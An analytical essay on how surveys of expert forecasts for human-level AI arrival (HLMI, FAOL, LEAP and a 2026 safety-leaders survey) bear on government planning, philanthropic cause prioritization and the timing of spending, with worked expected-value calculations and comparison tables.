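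The triggers are the weakest part of this advice. RAND cautions against treating its indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically. It concludes that nobody can specify thresholds and responses well enough in advance. That may be true, but the same history suggests that officials will ignore a trigger that commits them only to think again. Such a trigger would be harder to ignore if the plan named who must carry out the review and set a deadline for publishing it. Governments may also not notice when AI passes the threshold for AI research because, as RAND acknowledges, the companies hold the best data on it.

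### How much to spend on each scenario

An agency that followed all this advice could have a good plan for every scenario and still not know how to divide its budget among them. It could afford to write all the plans, but not to carry them all out. RAND tells planners not to debate precise probabilities, yet any division of the budget implies some judgment about how likely each scenario is.

Take a measure that helps only if human-level machines arrive by 2031. It is worth buying if the probability of that is higher than

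cost of the measure ÷ cost of the harm it would prevent

Suppose that a testing laboratory costs $200 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if human-level AI arrived by 2031. It is worth building if the probability of that arrival is above 2%. A retraining system that costs $1.5 billion and would prevent the same amount of harm needs a probability above 15%. The 2023 survey gives a probability of about 20% that machines will be able to do every task by 2031, and less than 10% that they will be able to do every occupation. The laboratory is clearly worth building on the first figure and probably on the second, but the retraining system is worth building only on the first.

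The objection to RAND's advice is therefore strong for expensive measures and weak for cheap ones. When a measure costs little compared with the harm it would prevent, a very rough probability is enough to justify it. Measures that are useful whatever happens need even less justification, so they are a good place to start. But a finance ministry mostly needs help with the expensive measures, where forecasters' disagreements can change the decision.

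RAND tells security agencies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which still requires probabilities because somebody has to decide what counts as plausible. Based on the HLMI answers, a planner who ignores anything below a 10% chance would prepare for 2027, and one who ignores anything below 20% would prepare for 2031. The planner could instead choose the plan with the least bad worst case. This avoids explicit probabilities, but the choice depends on which scenarios the planner considers, and leaving one out is the same as giving it a probability of zero.

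Some researchers have begun to collect the probabilities needed for budgeting. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked directly for the probability of each, which LEAP's question about similar scenarios had not done. Economists on average gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress. That figure combines two very different scenarios, so an agency considering a measure that helps only under rapid progress would need the probability of rapid progress alone.

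The same survey comes close to tying forecasts to choices in RAND's sense. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen to the US economy in each scenario. They also asked how much each of six policies would change economic growth and the share of adults in the workforce, both on current expectations and under rapid progress. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study as a working paper, though the views are the researchers' own. They thank people who attended a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic estimates for Congress, so at least some officials have discussed the work.

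These results suggest that even if a finance ministry knew the exact date human-level AI would arrive, it would still face most of its uncertainty about the economy. If progress is rapid, the economists expect the share of adults in the workforce to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but the range of plausible outcomes is wide. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, not of how soon such AI would exist. A security agency would gain more from knowing the date, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists.

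The survey also found that people who agree on forecasts can want different policies, so a date alone cannot settle which policy to choose. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with more AI but only 13.7% supported a government job guarantee, while the public favoured both kinds of measure.

### From the questionnaire to the official report

Even a well-worded survey goes out of date while officials are writing. The 2023 ESPAI results appeared in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* fifteen months after researchers answered the survey.

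| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI Impacts collects the answers |
| January 2024 | AI Impacts posts the preprint |
| 5 December 2024 | The experts finish writing their assessment |
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces its o3 model, and AI Impacts surveys researchers again |
| January 2025 | The assessment comes out, citing the answers from October 2023 |

AI Impacts was responsible for only about three of the fifteen months between the survey and the assessment's release, and most of the rest passed while the experts were writing. GPT-4 was the leading language model when the researchers answered. By the time governments could read the assessment, OpenAI had released o1, which was much better at mathematics and programming, and had announced o3, which was better still.

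The o3 results came too late for the main text, so Bengio added a note at the front. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought was out of reach. He also told readers to read the risk assessments with in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote them. Adding a note was an easy and honest way to deal with the problem, and more official documents could do the same.

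The delay was twice as long for RAND, whose review appeared thirty months after the same fieldwork. The review cites the journal version from October 2025, which makes the survey look only six months old. RAND's researchers knew the subject was moving quickly, since they note that four companies released major new models within 25 days while they were drafting. But they could not have cited newer ESPAI dates, because AI Impacts had not yet published the results of its December 2024 survey.

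Officials had a similar wait for the results of an older survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) argues that forecasts could improve policy. Its respondents, surveyed in late 2019, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The results were not posted until June 2022, the same month AI Impacts began collecting answers for its next round.

It is hard to know at the time how much a delay matters. The HLMI date had moved by thirteen years over a similar interval, between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. If the encyclopedia's date of 2042 for December 2024 is right, it had moved by another five years when the first edition came out. What the experts had written still held, because opinion kept moving in the direction they described. But an official who had used 2047 as a planning horizon would have been relying on an outdated date.

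Faster publication helps only partly. RAND notes that the team behind the international assessment had to issue two updates in the autumn of 2025 because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report to keep up. RAND argues that if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to guide decisions.

Even a panel that reports within weeks can fall behind AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute opened a round of LEAP on 20 April 2026, when AI could complete software tasks that take people an hour and a half, with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR added a newer model to its results. Most forecasters did not expect AI to reach three hours until the end of the year, but Todd estimates that it had already done so in April.

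Conditional forecasts, which RAND recommends, should stay useful for longer. Experts could estimate what would happen to jobs or security if AI could complete week-long projects by 2027, and what would happen if it could not. An official reading the document a year later would know which case had come true and could use that forecast.

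## How the dates enter decisions about which causes to fund

Charitable funders face the same uncertainty as governments, but they can also choose which problems to work on at all. A foundation could spend its next million dollars on malaria, on factory farming or on making AI safe. Cause prioritization means comparing such problems to find where extra money or work would do the most good. Funders in effective altruism usually compare them on three criteria, which multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

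scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by increasing resources by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources, so it is high when others are spending little.

The date when human-level AI arrives affects how important, tractable and neglected the work of preparing for it is. If it is centuries away, a funder who cares about the next few decades has little to gain from preparing for it. If it is five years away, a research programme that needs ten years will finish too late to help. And the longer it takes to arrive, the more time other funders have to take up the problem.

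### One project under two wordings

Suppose that a $1 million project does 100 units of good if human-level AI arrives by 2037, and none otherwise. In the October 2023 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2037. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. The project's expected value is therefore about 30 units using the answers about tasks (HLMI) and 10 using the answers about occupations (FAOL).

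| Good that the $1 million would do elsewhere | Decision using HLMI | Decision using FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | Fund the AI project | Fund the AI project |
| 20 units | Fund the AI project | Fund the alternative |
| 50 units | Fund the alternative | Fund the alternative |

The wording changes the decision only if the alternative is worth between 10 and 30 units. A funder who thinks AI is a hundred times as important as any other cause, or no more important, would make the same choice under either wording.

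Many other decisions don't depend on the wording either. If two AI projects are each valuable only if human-level AI arrives by 2037, the probability of arrival multiplies the value of both by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The wording also matters fairly little for slow projects. A project that does good only if human-level AI has not arrived by 2037 keeps 70% of its value on the HLMI answers and 90% on the FAOL answers, which is less than a third more.

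### Fast and slow projects

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar calculation in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book, and now considers that a mistake.

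The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or finishing a doctorate. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early. Ord thinks people who work on AI safety probably undervalue such projects, while governments and most academics do too little to prepare for an early arrival.

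A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* disagrees, arguing that work aimed at an early arrival achieves more for the same effort because fewer people are doing it, the world it has to suit is more like today's, and the danger is greater. If that is right, a funder should give early arrival more of the budget than its probability alone would justify.

Dates also matter to funders who don't work on AI. A health programme may lose its later benefits if AI kills the people it would have helped or makes them rich enough not to need it. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* describes a model that divides money between fast and slow programmes. In one example, the fast programme does five times as much good as the slow one in the first year, but a quarter as much in the long run.

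If the slow programme would do 100 units of good in total, the fast one does 25, all in the first year, when the slow one has done only 5. A donor choosing between them today should prefer the fast programme only if the chance that AGI ends the benefits after a year is above 79%, because

25 = 5*p* + 100(1 − *p*) when *p* ≈ 0.79

Neither of the survey's dates is close to that. The result would be less lopsided if AGI might arrive after, say, three years, when the slow programme would be partly finished.

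The date sometimes changes how funders support a cause, but not which cause they choose. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, writes as a funder of alternatives to meat. If AI soon speeds up the science of growing meat from cells, regulation may become the main obstacle, which would make funding policy work more attractive. But in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who helps a charity distribute bed nets more efficiently writes that AGI dates don't affect their daily work.

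### Spending now or later

A donor can also invest the money and give more later. In the spending model's example, savings grow by 5% a year, and the donor subtracts 3% because other disasters may happen or good opportunities may run out, which leaves a gain of 2% a year from waiting. If money becomes useless once human-level AI arrives, waiting is worthwhile only when the yearly chance of arrival is below 2%.

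In the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the chance that it has not yet arrived falls from 90% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, which implies a yearly risk of arrival of about 2.9%. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the chance falls from 90% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, which implies about 0.7% a year. The donor should therefore spend now if relying on the HLMI answers, but save if relying on the FAOL answers.

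But money might become more useful as AI advances. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, the philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that large donors should invest now and wait for the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, before giving their money away. On that view, an early date makes saving more attractive because the wait is shorter. The paper replies that some preparations can't be bought at the last minute, such as building pilot factories or testing which crops grow in a nuclear winter. So donors have to judge what money will buy near the arrival date before the date is of much use to them.

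### What Open Philanthropy took from the surveys

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the best-documented case of a large funder deciding how much weight the surveys deserve. Muehlhauser (2015) reviewed the evidence on arrival dates for the funder and found only one survey without a serious problem in how respondents were chosen. It was the part of Müller and Bostrom's survey sent to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. The respondents' median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070.

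Muehlhauser concluded that surveys and trends in computing power suggested human-level AI would arrive this century, "but only weakly", and gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years. Muehlhauser also reported that changing somebody's mind about one of their reasons for a date rarely changed the date itself, so people's stated reasons may have had little to do with how they arrived at it.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the organisation, used this review when deciding whether to make AI a priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. AI that could do most of the world's jobs would count as transformative, for example, whereas FAOL requires far more.

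Karnofsky wrote that surveys gave "relatively little to go on", mainly because respondents seemed to answer off the cuff. They might also have been too enthusiastic about AI or failed to allow for how fast the field was growing. His estimate relied much more on long discussions with three young researchers, all friends: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others listed the main abilities that AI still lacked and asked how each might be achieved. The list was not obviously long, and no item clearly needed decades of work.

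The surveys still served as a check that the estimate could have failed. Karnofsky wrote that a much later 10% date from the experts would have led to quite different thinking. AI Impacts ran its first survey that same year, and the result of this check would have depended on how the question was worded. Among respondents who gave years, the median date for a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was later than the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Karnofsky could reasonably have replied that a late date for automating every job is weak evidence about when AI will do most of them.

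By 2021 Open Philanthropy had commissioned or written several detailed reports, and Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* puts their results in a table with the survey.

| Source in Karnofsky's 2021 table | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, on human-level AI | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's model of training costs | More than 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
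| Estimate from the time and effort already spent on AI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | More than 10% | About 50% | About 67% |

Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 are almost the same as the survey's, but they agree nearly as well with Cotra's model, so the match doesn't show which source shaped them. Karnofsky's text suggests that the models did. It calls the estimates an overall conclusion from the technical reports and describes signs that AI researchers "aren't thinking too hard about the matter". Karnofsky compares relying only on these researchers to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, a later check by outsiders, judged the estimates reasonable given the technical reports. That judgment doesn't show whether the reports are right.

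The surveys are even less prominent now. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that its yearly commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and will probably exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its head of AI grantmaking mentions that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, but names no survey. The writer's own forecast has also moved earlier because of recent progress, AI that writes software by itself, AI companies' revenue, and daily use of the systems. The expected arrival of new donors is another reason to spend quickly, because organisations need time to grow before they can use large sums well.

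### How other advisers use them

80,000 Hours draws a stronger conclusion from the 2023 survey than Coefficient Giving does. It distrusts the dates and prefers to reason from the causes of AI progress, but it takes the survey as evidence that a significant share of the field considered something like AGI a realistic near-term possibility.

Ord uses the same survey to show how widely researchers disagree, and argues from this that nobody should plan around a single date. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Conrad thinks AGI is at least 50% likely within one to six years, and cites well-known forecasters, statements from AI companies and tests of what AI can do, but no survey of researchers.

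These funders and advisers seem to have formed their views on grounds other than the survey's date. Some cite the survey to support those views, some cite it to show disagreement, and some leave it out. If the published date had been 2060 instead of 2047, few of their grants would probably have been different.

### AI safety leaders and AI researchers

People who lead work on AI safety expect human-level AI much earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2023. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people working on risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees when they expected AGI. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy,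 better and more cheaply than people. Like AI Impacts, the organisers told respondents to consider when this would be feasible, not when it would be adopted.

| Group | Answers collected | 50% chance by | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 2033 | More than 90% of roles |
| People at AI conferences | 2018 | 2043 | 90% of tasks people are paid to do |
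| AI researchers, HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 | Every task |
| AI researchers, FAOL | October 2023 | 2116 | Every occupation |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Nearly all non-physical work |

The safety leaders' date is 83 years earlier than the researchers' date for FAOL, but much of that gap must come from the difference in targets, which were 90% of jobs for the leaders and all jobs for the researchers. The conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a target closer to the leaders', and its date is only ten years later than theirs, even though its respondents answered eight years before the leaders did.

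Recent news doesn't explain everything, though, and who gets asked clearly matters a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP experts roughly two months after the summit survey. Although LEAP's target leaves out physical work, which several summit respondents said had made their own dates later, its date is seventeen years later than the leaders'.

The case for deferring to the safety leaders is that they think about advanced AI as part of their job, while few of the 2023 respondents had thought much about when HLMI would arrive. Researchers in general also underestimated recent progress, by a wide margin in mathematics. But anyone who thought AGI was a century away would be unlikely to make a career of preventing disasters from it. Readers of the summit results also pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that many had read the same memos.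 Answers from 59 people who learn from one another provide much less evidence than 59 independent answers would.

Neither group has earned complete deference. Nobody appears to have scored the summit attendees' past forecasts as a group, and extra thought did little for the political experts whom Tetlock studied. A funder could give each group half the weight. By 2033, straight lines through the researchers' answers give about 22% for HLMI and 7% for FAOL, while the leaders' median is 50%. The averages are 36% and about 29%. The choice of wording then changes the value of a project by a factor of 1.3 instead of three. (This is a rough blend, since the leaders were judging an easier target.)

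Dates are also linked to disagreement within AI safety. In the summit survey, attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing AI from seizing power, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. The dates may not have caused this difference, because people who are frightened of AI might both expect AGI sooner and want more spent on preventing a takeover.

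### Whether the community defers selectively

Critics say that people in effective altruism quote AI researchers who agree with them and find reasons to discount those who don't. In the forum post discussed earlier, a skeptic of early AGI asks for a principled reason to believe forecasts much earlier than those of AI researchers and superforecasters, and reports never having heard one.

Some of the evidence supports the critics. In the 2021 table, Karnofsky used the earlier of the survey's two dates and noted only that "slightly differently phrased questions" had produced much later dates. He also said the estimates were close to the researchers', though he doubted that researchers had thought hard about theirs. 80,000 Hours cites the HLMI date as evidence that early arrival is realistic and suggests that respondents may not have considered the FAOL question carefully.

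Karnofsky's 2016 post is evidence against the charge of being selective. The survey of highly cited scientists agreed with the estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years, and Karnofsky still gave it little weight. Advisers would be easier to judge if they all wrote down how much weight a survey deserves before seeing its results.

The critics don't consistently defer to the researchers either. The sceptical post puts the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under 0.1%, far below the researchers' figure on either wording. It treats every forecast as a guess, and argues only that people who do trust forecasts should look at all of them. This position is consistent, but it gives nobody a reason to adopt the researchers' later dates.

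*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* makes the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy had "bad AI timelines" and let them control its funding. A reader replied that Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 had not obviously aged worse than the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2017 bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

Vasco Grilo (2025) presents Adamczewski's analysis in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* and offers a $10,000 bet. Grilo pays if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolves by the end of 2028, and the other person pays if it doesn't. Grilo also approached some prominent people who worry about AI, but none had accepted. Grilo thought the most likely explanation was that they did not really believe in early dates.

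There are better explanations for refusing the bet. At even odds, only someone who thinks superintelligence will more likely than not arrive by the end of 2028 should accept. Even a year later, only 22% of the summit respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2030, so most of them could refuse without hypocrisy. Winning might also be worthless, because superintelligent AI could leave the winner dead or so rich that $10,000 wouldn't matter.

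Grilo answered that a later deadline could make up for the risk of not being paid. Suppose that the other person gives superintelligence a 60% chance by the deadline, and thinks Grilo would then pay 80% of the time. Their expected profit, as a share of the stake, is

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08

This works for people who only worry that they won't be paid, but no deadline helps someone who expects to die before collecting. The sceptic can instead pay first and get the money back, with extra, if nothing has happened by the deadline. Grilo reports having made a bet like this. But most people in AI safety base their case on a modest chance of early arrival, which an even-odds bet doesn't test. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2028 should want to risk $1,000 to win $9,000, and a sceptic who gives it 1% should be happy to take the other side.

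### Whether a modest chance is enough

Supporters of AI safety work reply that their case doesn't depend on the median researcher expecting human-level AI soon. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the stakes more than justify the work even at a 10% chance that it matters within 20 years. If the chance of transformative AI in that period had been negligible, Karnofsky would have given the work a lower priority among Open Philanthropy's causes but still funded it.

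The argument works only if the loss from acting too early is not too large. Suppose that AI safety work does ten times as much good as the best alternative if human-level AI arrives by 2037. If human-level AI doesn't arrive by then, the work may still be half as useful as the alternative, or it may be useless or harmful. The table gives the expected value of the safety work, with the alternative worth 1.

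| If human-level AI has not arrived by 2037, the work is | 10% chance (FAOL) | 30% chance (HLMI) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as the alternative | 1.45 | 3.35 |
| Useless | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Harmful, by half as much as the alternative helps | 0.55 | 2.65 |

The AI work is the better choice to fund in every case at 30%, but at 10% the decision depends only on what the work is worth if AI comes late.

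Much of the AI work funded now would probably keep some value even if transformative AI is far away. Coefficient Giving considers most of its AI work worth doing in that case. *Preparing despite uncertainty*, whose author expects AGI later than many in the field do, argues that existing AI will reshape government, the economy and security anyway, so many of the same preparations will be useful. Training researchers and building institutions also take a long time, so starting early is less wasteful.

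But warnings about AI could do harm. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that publicity about AI risk would lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. Ord thinks that if years pass without a transformation, people may dismiss everyone who warned of one, and he expects some of this in 2027 because so many people took the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. Funders can reduce this risk by quoting a range of dates and by not backing campaigns whose credibility depends on one predicted year.

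A modest chance was also a stronger reason for funding in 2016 than it is now, because the field was so small. Open Philanthropy reported in 2015 that two of the main institutes working on AI risk had budgets of about $1 million each. Another $1 million would have increased their combined resources by half, but it would add only 0.1% to the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. On neglectedness alone, an extra dollar is therefore worth about 500 times less, a far bigger change than the factor of three between the survey's wordings. Tractability has probably risen, since there are now more good projects to fund, but it would have to rise enormously to cancel this out.

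The size of the chance still matters most when people disagree about whether it is modest or negligible. If AI work is useful only if human-level AI arrives by 2033, it has to do about 5 times as much good in that case as the alternative to be equally worth funding, based on the HLMI answers. The multiple rises to about 14 on the FAOL answers and to 1,000 on the sceptical author's 0.1%.
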